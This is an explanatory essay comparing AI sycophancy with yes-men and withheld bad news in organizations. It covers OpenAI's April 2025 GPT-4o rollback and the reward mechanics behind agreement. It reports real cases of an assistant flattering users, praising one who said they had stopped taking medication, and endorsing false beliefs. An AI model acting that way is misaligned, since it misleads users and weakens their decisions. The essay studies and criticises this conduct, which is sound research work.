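# Sycophancy in AI assistants compared with flattery and withheld bad news in organizations

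## What do a flattering assistant and a yes-man have in common?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often agree with users and praise them more than the facts support, which researchers call sycophancy. Employees have long done much the same to their superiors, and they also keep bad news from them. Psychologists and management scholars have studied these habits since the 1960s. Their work and the newer work on AI use different terms for overlapping behaviours, so a comparison has to begin with the behaviours themselves.

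Suppose the owner of a bakery wants to open four new shops within a year. Under her plan, loan repayments start in March, but none of the new shops will earn anything before the summer. She shows the plan to her finance manager, who reports to her, and then pastes it into an AI assistant. Both reply that the plan is bold and unusually well thought through and that four is the right number of shops, but neither mentions the loan.

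Praise, agreement and silence about a flaw often occur together, but they don't have to. The manager could say he would open only two shops, then call the owner's reasoning brilliant. He could approve all four without offering any praise. Or he could fix two typos in the summary and hand the plan back. Few people would call that flattery, but the owner would still know no more about March than she did before.

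In AI models, praise and agreement differ in internal activity as well as in wording. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between responses that showed one of these behaviours and responses that did not. They could then add or subtract that difference while the model ran. Adding the difference for praise produced more compliments but barely changed how often the model accepted false claims such as 18 − 12 = 5. Adding the difference for false agreement had little effect on praise. Most of the test material was artificial, with compliments that the researchers had written in, though the separation also held in unscripted conversations. The study did not look at silence.

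### The employee's side

The usual term for the manager's compliments is ingratiation, which means behaviour that makes a person more likeable to someone whose favour is useful. The social psychologist Edward Jones set out the idea in 1964, and organizational researchers still draw on it. In *Set up for a Fall*, a study of flattery toward American chief executives, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) concentrate on two core forms, flattery and opinion conformity. Opinion conformity means expressing or overstating agreement with another person's view. They regard it as indirect flattery, since whoever endorses the boss's opinion also endorses her judgement. Both forms work through liking and reciprocity, because people warm to those who seem to think well of them and feel indebted when complimented.

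Some researchers define ingratiation broadly enough to include doing favours and self-promotion. Jones and his colleagues objected that self-promoters want to look competent, whereas ingratiators want to be liked. Evidence supports the narrower sense, because the two core forms reliably made people likeable and self-promotion did not.

None of this covers the loan. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on unwelcome news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) credits the term to a 1970 paper by Rosen and Tesser. At work this reluctance can lead to employee silence, which *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines as withholding suggestions, concerns or information about problems from someone higher up. The opposite is called voice. Psych Safety's summary of that review, also titled *Employee Voice and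 Silence*, points out that a person with nothing to say is not being silent in this sense. If the finance manager never noticed the March repayments, he made a different kind of mistake.

Upward filtering means that unfavourable news disappears, softens or arrives late as it passes from subordinates to superiors. In a large company, even if each layer of management trims the news only a little, the board can hear something quite different from what workers on the shop floor know.

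Silence and agreement can also reinforce each other. The interview study *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* quotes a man in information systems who described slipping into "a detached mode" that made him a "yes man". He seems to have agreed more out of resignation than to win favour.

### The assistant's side

A popular early definition of sycophancy in AI research, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) takes from Sharma and colleagues, was the narrow tendency to give answers that match a user's beliefs rather than true ones. The word now covers an assistant's broader tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or its own best judgement support.

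*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response should count as sycophantic only if the user gives some cue, the response moves toward that cue, and the movement reduces accuracy, scrutiny or correction. Warmth and honest agreement do not count under this test. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) excludes text written in the user's voice from its taxonomy, such as an upbeat letter the bakery owner asks the assistant to write to her bank. It also distinguishes endorsing a user's plan from endorsing what users believe about themselves.

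Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call this second kind of endorsement social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of the user's actions, outlook or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim. In their example, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the assistant replies that the user did nothing wrong and the actions make sense. The assistant contradicts what the user said but gives the answer the user was hoping for. A researcher who counted only agreement with stated claims would score this exchange as healthy independence.

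*ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests for social sycophancy, builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the value people draw from their self-image. An assistant can preserve a user's face actively, by affirming a flattering picture of them, or through avoidance, by hinting at problems instead of criticizing directly. A manager does something similar when they correct two typos in a plan but don't mention its larger problems.

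Developers build an AI assistant in two main stages, pretraining and preference training. In pretraining, a model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and the developer's software adjusts it after its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet much of an assistant. Preference training supplies most of the manner users recognise. The model produces several responses to the same request, people mark the ones they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The second model can then score new responses in bulk, and this score, called the reward signal, makes similar responses more or less likely in future. Raters may well prefer accuracy, and developers can add other checks, but the basic procedure rewards whatever people approve of. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites the effusive GPT-4o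 update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 as a case where approval had come to favour cheerful, unconfrontational answers.

### Where the match holds and where it fails

The comparison between AI assistants and people in organizations holds fairly well for praise and agreement. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "opinion conformity" to describe models in *BASIL*, their method for measuring sycophancy.

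Silence fits the comparison less well, partly because AI researchers have studied it less. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by the behaviour they studied. Forty-four looked at assistants that openly give in to a user's factual or logical error, eleven at assistants that carry on without correcting a flawed premise, and only five at assistants that soften or avoid uncomfortable feedback. The team also asked 106 researchers to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference that showed only in tone or in avoided criticism averaged 0.21, which is close to neutral. Organizational researchers treat this second behaviour as a major problem in its own right, but many AI researchers hesitate to call it sycophancy. A low sycophancy score may therefore be weak evidence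 of whether an assistant would have mentioned the loan.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the most direct published comparison of flattering assistants and yes-men in *Alignment Without Understanding*. They see the same outward behaviour in both: disproportionate agreement, uncritical validation and suppressed dissent. They also expect recipients to react similarly, since people respond warmly to a computer's compliments even when they recognise them as insincere.

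The differences lie mostly in the relationship with the person being flattered. The finance manager has a career that the owner can help or harm, and he can adjust what he tells her based on how she took the last bad news. Both of them know he ranks below her, which gives her a reason to discount what he says. The assistant has no salary to protect and usually answers a stranger. Its role is also vague. Du and colleagues note that users may treat it as an assistant, an expert or a confidant, sometimes within one conversation. An owner who would dismiss a subordinate's compliment might believe the same words from an "expert".

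Du and colleagues add two contrasts. Skilled human flatterers create openings for praise, while assistants mostly react to what the user has already revealed. Other people often witness flattery at work and may roll their eyes at it, but nobody else sees the owner's evening conversation.

The contrast between a colleague and a stranger is real but easy to exaggerate. Some assistants now draw on earlier conversations, and Ye and colleagues point to early evidence that sycophancy can grow over repeated interactions. People also hold back bad news from strangers. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers deliberately "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. The finders had no career at stake with the recipient, yet when the message was important, they were more likely to return cards with good news than cards with bad news in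 every city except Madrid.

### Does the word imply a motive?

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters to gain something. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to ancient Athens, where it referred to people who made false accusations for personal advantage, and notes that it assumes human agency. The paper suggests "agreeableness bias" as a more careful label when nobody has measured how people perceive the responses. Germani and Spitale argue that "complacency" is the better word because models have no interests and no notion of advantage. They also worry that calling models sycophantic directs blame at the software and away from the developers who chose what to reward. By contrast, *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, classifies sycophancy as deception, though it allows that it may be a sophisticated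 kind of imitation.

The objection has force against careless uses of the word, but it assumes that human motives are simpler than the evidence suggests. Dibble asked American students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result. Students who imagined a failing score were far more reluctant to share it than those who imagined a pass, at 5.4 against 2.3 on a seven-point scale. Fear of distressing the friend predicted this reluctance much better than fear of taking the blame. Because the study used an imaginary situation and a friend rather than a boss, it cannot show what the finance manager feels, but it does show that people can withhold bad news out of something like kindness. Flattery, too, may be sincere by the time anyone hears it. James Westphal and Guy Shani suspected that successful ingratiators first talk themselves into liking their target, according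 to the British Psychological Society's description of their research.

Ye and colleagues sensibly keep the word "sycophancy" but use it for a pattern in a model's outputs, without assuming intent. That is enough to compare what the bakery owner hears and what she does next. Motive matters again when someone tries to change the behaviour, because reassurance might help a frightened employee but has no obvious counterpart in a reward signal.

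### What would settle the comparison

The first step is to find out which behaviour is more common, which requires a rule for counting cases. For praise, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, estimate how much a person's contribution and expected ability warrant, then count only the excess. "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who gets a sum right but would be absurd for an engineer. Agreement is difficult to count because a user's opinion can be evidence. An owner with twenty years in the trade, for example, may know that four shops are feasible. Atwell and colleagues therefore ask a model for a probability, ask again after adding that some unnamed person expects the outcome, and then ask with the user as that person. Any extra shift at the last step comes from the opinion being the user's. For silence, a researcher has to establish that the employee knew of the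 flaw, or that the assistant would have raised it in response to a neutral request.

An assistant's rate of flattery also needs to be compared with how people answered the same questions. For part of their human baseline, Cheng and colleagues used popular Reddit replies and responses from professional advice columnists. These writers lose nothing by telling a stranger he is wrong. Even if assistants flatter more than they do, assistants may not flatter more than finance managers. A fair comparison would use matched situations in which the human speaker also has something to lose.

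Flattery and withheld bad news do damage by changing people's decisions. If the owner enjoys the compliment, or trusts the assistant more because of it, that matters only if she then chooses differently than she would have after a frank reply. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning people to flattering or frank advice, or to receiving or missing a piece of bad news, and then checking the quality of their choices. A silent manager can ruin a company, but a popular assistant that is only mildly sycophantic may do more harm in total because it affects a great many small decisions.

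Calling either behaviour correctable would require a remedy that, when tested against a comparison group, lastingly changed what people or models say. It would also have to change the behaviour that causes the trouble. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 still scored as substantially sycophantic on the *ELEPHANT* tests of personal advice after OpenAI made changes to reduce sycophancy. Overcorrection would also be a failure. An assistant that found fault with every plan would be no more useful to the owner than one that admired them all, and she would soon stop listening to a manager who objected to everything.

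## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025?

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had launched the model in May 2024 and had adjusted its personality several times since. In the last week of April, the company released another adjustment that made the model flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two explanations and reporters later interviewed dozens of its staff.

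### From release to rollback

The dates here come from OpenAI's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company told users to expect better memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they rewrote the system prompt, the instructions that a developer's software places before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day because they wanted to keep the service stable.

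After OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday, some outsiders wrongly blamed the old prompt for the sycophancy. The software developer Willison (2025) compared the two prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI model designer had also said on X that the launch prompt had unintended effects. But Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause, and other observers thought the line had been there much longer. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that the update changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. New instructions could reduce the behaviour for a night or two, but OpenAI had to replace the model to remove it.

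### What the model told people

A Reddit user pitched GPT-4o a joke business selling literal "shit on a stick". The model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and congratulated the user on having thought through production, safety and marketing (Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). It also suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat (2025). The bakery owner's assistant made the same kind of mistake with a more plausible plan.

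Another user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening. CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." A third user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT replied that this was not "wrong" and just showed what the user valued.

The screenshots cannot show how often the model behaved this way, because people posted these exchanges for being startling and some users were plainly baiting the model. Neither of OpenAI's explanations gives a rate. Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on the medication case. The company did accept the general charge, and wrote that besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

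### How several improvements added up to a fault

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said little else about the cause. Willison found it "relatively thin". OpenAI's second explanation, published on 2 May, described how the sycophancy arose.

ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The models' behavior depends heavily on how much weight each signal gets. OpenAI's primary signal had been limiting sycophancy.

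For the April update, OpenAI's engineers combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when they assessed it alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the model even more agreeable.

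Two changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose, with invented scores, that a frank reply gets 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If all the weight starts on the primary signal, shifting a fifth of it to approval leaves the frank reply ahead by 7.4 to 6.6, so an engineer who tested either of two such shifts alone would still see the frank reply win. Together, the two shifts put the flattering reply ahead by 7.2 to 6.8.

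The thumbs data was weak because the person rating a response is usually the person who wrote the prompt. According to Interconnects, sycophancy probably arises largely from this overlap. Someone who has just described their business plan is a poor judge of whether praise for it is deserved. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

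In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it presented the thumbs signal as something the update introduced. Perhaps OpenAI used the same data in another way for earlier models, but it did not explain the difference.

### Four checks before launch

The update went through four kinds of review. One was offline evaluation, in which the model answered prepared sets of questions that tested its mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. The results generally looked good.

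Safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI did not publish the update's safety results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the finalists were the candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, so the update presumably did well.

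The company then gave the candidates to small groups of users and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users liked the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, and four employees told the reporters that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. The company chose HH because of these results, but they were nearly useless for detecting sycophancy. The trial measured approval, which the new training had begun to over-reward, so a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well.

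In the remaining and least formal check, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour felt slightly off. They were right, but they had no measurements to counter the trial results.

OpenAI's deployment tests did not measure sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process. This is hard to excuse as a gap in the science, because OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy for its models, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

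### A warning that managers heard and overruled

OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and testers' subjective doubts. It launched the model because trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". By OpenAI's account, staff raised their concern before the launch, but decision-makers gave it less weight than the test results and user trials, so this was not a case of employee silence. Making it safer to speak up would have done little. A rule about how much weight to give concerns that tests had not measured might have helped more.

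According to the reporters, members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and validated the user too readily. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing.

Both statements could be true if the channel was separate from the formal test reports. But if colleagues were discussing "sycophancy" while the people approving the launch heard only that the model felt "slightly off", that would be a mild form of upward filtering. The public evidence doesn't settle whether that happened. Discounting still looks like the main failure, since even in OpenAI's version the people who decided knew about the doubts.

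There had been an earlier warning. In March, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into them. Because the emails praised ChatGPT, an organization that watched only for complaints could easily have missed the warning.

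### What the company's account cannot settle

OpenAI was explaining its own mistake within days of making it, and called its view of the cause an "early assessment". In its two explanations, the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious way to find out how much the signal mattered. It also did not give a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or say who approved it.

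That July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, also asked what OpenAI had known about sycophancy beforehand, what scores a model needed for release and what testing had confirmed the fixes. It noted that the company had not arranged any independent verification. The brief is less convincing where it links the update to a year of departures from OpenAI's safety teams and reported cuts in testing time. Those events came first, but nothing published shows they affected the April decision.

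The New York Times investigation is the closest thing to an outside check on OpenAI's explanation. Its reporters spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Staff told them, much as OpenAI had said, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This gives the explanation some support, but not independent support, because the sources came from the organization that had made the diagnosis.

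The investigation's account of the rollback is less favorable to OpenAI. The company had said that users were back on a version with "more balanced responses". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which would include GG. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

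The rollback removed the most blatant flattery but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these conversations began before the April update. The cases cannot show how common such crises were or what caused them, but they suggest that sycophancy in ChatGPT lasted longer than four days.

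Another reason OpenAI corrected the model quickly was that its flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said GPT-4o had been "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered more skilfully might have pleased the trial users just as much without producing screenshots that people wanted to share.

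### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI visibly did some of this. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The *GPT-5 System Card*, released with OpenAI's next flagship model in August, lists lower sycophancy among the model's advances. According to the passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of test messages and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In October, the *Addendum to GPT-5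 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance.

The central promise is much harder to check because release notes and system cards describe models that shipped. They would not show whether a tester's hunch had ever stopped a model from being released.

### The users who wanted it back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Complaints soon filled a public question-and-answer session that Altman was holding on Reddit (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

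Some people took the loss very hard. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." The paper's comments are a selection, so they don't show how widespread this feeling was.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and found that 402, or about 27%, showed personal attachment, such as treating the model as a companion. Other posts came from people who had built their work around GPT-4o, or who resented losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. All the posts came from the campaign, so they may not be representative of ordinary users.

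VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* relays the view that the campaign against retiring GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people that they fought to keep it. This view has some merit, but it underplays the other reasons people gave, since someone can miss the model's warm manner without wanting to hear that every idea is genius.

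The two episodes must have looked similar to OpenAI, though. Trial users had preferred the more validating model in April, a vocal group of paying customers did in August, and the company gave way both times. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

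### Retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had asked for. Campaigners objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. This is a fair objection to treating 0.1% as the share of users who preferred the model. ChatGPT has so many users that even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

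OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The protests continued. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a vigil on 28 February at which more than thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. By 11 October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. By then, some campaigners had stopped asking for the model's return to ChatGPT and instead wanted OpenAI to publish its weights, or at least promise not to delete them.

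Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version. On 14 October, it gave notice that the August and November 2024 versions will shut down on 14 January 2027. All three are older than the March 2025 version that a coalition of campaigners has asked the company to release.

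## Why does rewarding approval produce agreement?

People often can't check whether the advice they get is correct, so if they reward the adviser, the reward has to depend on something they can judge, such as whether the advice sounds right to them. OpenAI used ChatGPT's thumbs-up button to reward the model this way in April 2025, and many employers reward employees this way in annual reviews. In the early 1990s, economists worked out how such rewards affect employees, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI models.

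### Paying an employee to guess the boss's opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that pay people according to a supervisor's subjective judgement of their work. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss needs to know some number. An employee can research it, and the harder he works, the smaller his error. The boss also has her own, rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can base his pay only on how close his report comes to her estimate.

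Rewarding an employee for matching his manager's estimate is reasonable as long as he doesn't know what she thinks. They are both trying to get the right answer, so an employee who does the research will usually come closer to her estimate than one who makes up a figure. But if he can find out her opinion, he can earn the reward by learning what she thinks instead of researching the problem.

Suppose the bakery owner wants to know the cost of fitting out a new shop. Her finance manager collects quotes and estimates 100, in thousands of dollars. His estimate has an error variance of 4, meaning that his squared error averages 4 and a typical error is about 2. The owner has her own estimate, with an error variance of 9. She hasn't told him what it is, but he overhears a remark that suggests 80. The remark is an imprecise guide to her estimate, which adds a variance of 3. Neither of them knows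 anything else about the cost.

An honest finance manager would give the remark some weight, since the owner may know something. As evidence about the true cost, it has a variance of 12, which is her error plus the imprecision of the remark. The best estimate weights each figure by one divided by its variance, so the quotes count three times as much as the remark:

¾ × 100 + ¼ × 80 = 95

His pay, however, depends on matching the owner's estimate. (Assume that it falls with the square of the distance between the two figures.) He therefore needs to predict what she thinks, and for that purpose his quotes are the poorer guide. They differ from her estimate by his error and hers together, a variance of 13, while the remark differs from it by only 3. The weights swing the other way:

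3/16 × 100 + 13/16 × 80 = 83.75

A gap of 20 is improbably wide for errors this small, but it makes the two reports easy to tell apart. The finance manager has moved 16.25 away from his own research, 5 as a sensible response to evidence and 11.25 as flattery.

The owner can correct for only some of this, even if she knows exactly how the adviser weighted his figures, though not what he overheard. Her typical error is 3 with no adviser, and about 1.7 if she combines her own estimate with an honest report. With the shaded report it is about 2.8 even after the best possible correction, so she still loses most of what he learned.

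The size of the distortion depends on how much he knows about her opinion. Without the remark, he would report 100. If she had told him her estimate outright, he would earn the most by reporting exactly 80 and would have no financial reason to collect quotes.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may be better off without incentive pay. Its workers would put in less effort but would still have reason to be honest. He also expects firms with this problem to centralize their decisions more than they otherwise would.

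Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute how hard the trade-off is to avoid. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they show that a suitably designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. This weakens Prendergast's result as a claim about what is possible, but less so as an account of ordinary workplaces, where a supervisor's impression often decides the bonus and nobody has designed a contract to keep reports honest.

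The objection in *Why Yes Men* is more troubling, because it concerns how bosses behave. In the model, a sensible boss would hide her opinion until the last possible moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that a manager's own bosses will think poorly of her if her staff disagree with her, so she gains from open agreement even if it teaches her nothing. This is a guess, but it would explain why bosses reveal their opinions, which the model does not.

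Agreement isn't always a distortion. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that a boss's instruction contains information, so a subordinate may reasonably follow it against his own evidence. They add that if only the subordinate knows how good his information is, he may defy the boss to look competent. An employee who always disagrees might therefore also be managing his reputation.

### How preference training magnifies a small leaning

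Preference training also uses approval as a stand-in for quality. Engineers call the model that learns to predict raters' choices a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard formula that connects choices to scores. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability that raters prefer A = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

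Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If it is zero, raters split evenly, and as it grows they choose A more often.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the model can either agree or correct the user, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The formula implies a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

In the next step, software adjusts the assistant to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The size of the penalty is a number called β. Under ideal conditions, the best compromise is

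new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the model initially gave the agreeable wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80%, and that β is 0.1. The gap of 0.20 divided by 0.1 is about 2, so training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about exp(2), or roughly 7.4. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.86, a probability of about 65%. The raters were almost evenly divided, but the trained model now tells most people with this false belief that they are right.

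The result is very sensitive to β. The probability of the wrong answer would rise from 20% to only about 23% if β were 1, a heavy penalty, but to 93% if β were 0.05. A developer who raises β makes a trade-off similar to that of Prendergast's firm when it gives up incentive pay. The model is under less pressure to please raters, but it also improves less in everything else they reward.

The training amplifies whatever preference the raters have, whether or not it is for flattery. If they had chosen the correct answer 55% of the time, the same training at a β of 0.1 would have cut the frequency of the wrong answer from 20% to about 3%.

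Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) Sycophancy increases when agreeable responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses. The effect is small if the starting model rarely gives the agreeable answer. With the numbers above, a model that gave it 1% of the time before training would give it only about 7% of the time afterward.

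They also show that counting which side raters usually take can wrongly predict whether training will increase agreement. For example, raters might choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is grotesque. The first nine pairs each contribute a reward gap of about +0.20, but the tenth contributes −2.94, so the average is slightly negative. Gentle training on these preferences would reduce agreement, because raters' strong dislike of it in one pair outweighs their mild preference for it in the other nine.

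These formulas describe an ideal case in which the reward model has unlimited data and training finds the exact optimum. Real training only approximates this, so the 65% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any assistant.

### What raters reward in practice

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They took a public dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of responses, had a language model label how the responses in each pair differed, and tested which differences predicted the choice. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors. In a separate test, people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

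For some time, many researchers attributed sycophancy to rewarding approval, but newer evidence is more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta graded how far responses in three sets of human comparisons validated the user. They also judged whether the user's claim deserved validation, which simply counting agreement would miss.

Raters preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one in all three datasets, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result. Excluding ties, the more validating response won about 59%, 59% and 52% of the time, so the 55% in the worked example is realistic. But much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is not a mistake to reward.

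When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more validating response had an advantage of 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on responses to their own prompts. It had a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. The projects differed in their raters, questions and instructions, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. Still, it is consistent with the suspicion that people are poor judges of replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to reward agreement with it.

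The Meta researchers point out that a model trained on a dataset full of deserved agreement may still learn that agreeing with users earns reward in general, including when the users are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models prompts that contained a user's mistake, along with 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses got the higher average score. The team then had an assistant write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

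*One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions that reward models had scored correctly and added a user's suggestion of a different answer. The models switched to the suggested answer in about 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. On school mathematics, a small model switched 60% of the time and a larger one from the same family 25%. Greater capability seems to help, but a reward model that switches on a quarter of the questions it had scored correctly is still a poor safeguard against flattery.

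Replacing human raters with AI doesn't remove the bias toward agreement. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers asked Gemma, a Google model, to choose between responses using the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Part of the reason may be that written instructions can reward agreement under the name of a more appealing value. The Meta team asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The team then trained copies of a small Llama model on rules for 20 such values, and other copies on rules that favoured each value's opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately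 in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. The difference was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### What was there before the raters

Models are already sycophantic before preference training begins, so rewarding approval can't be the whole explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually add a stage called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies to requests. By the end of that stage, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons,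 by an average of 4.2 points.

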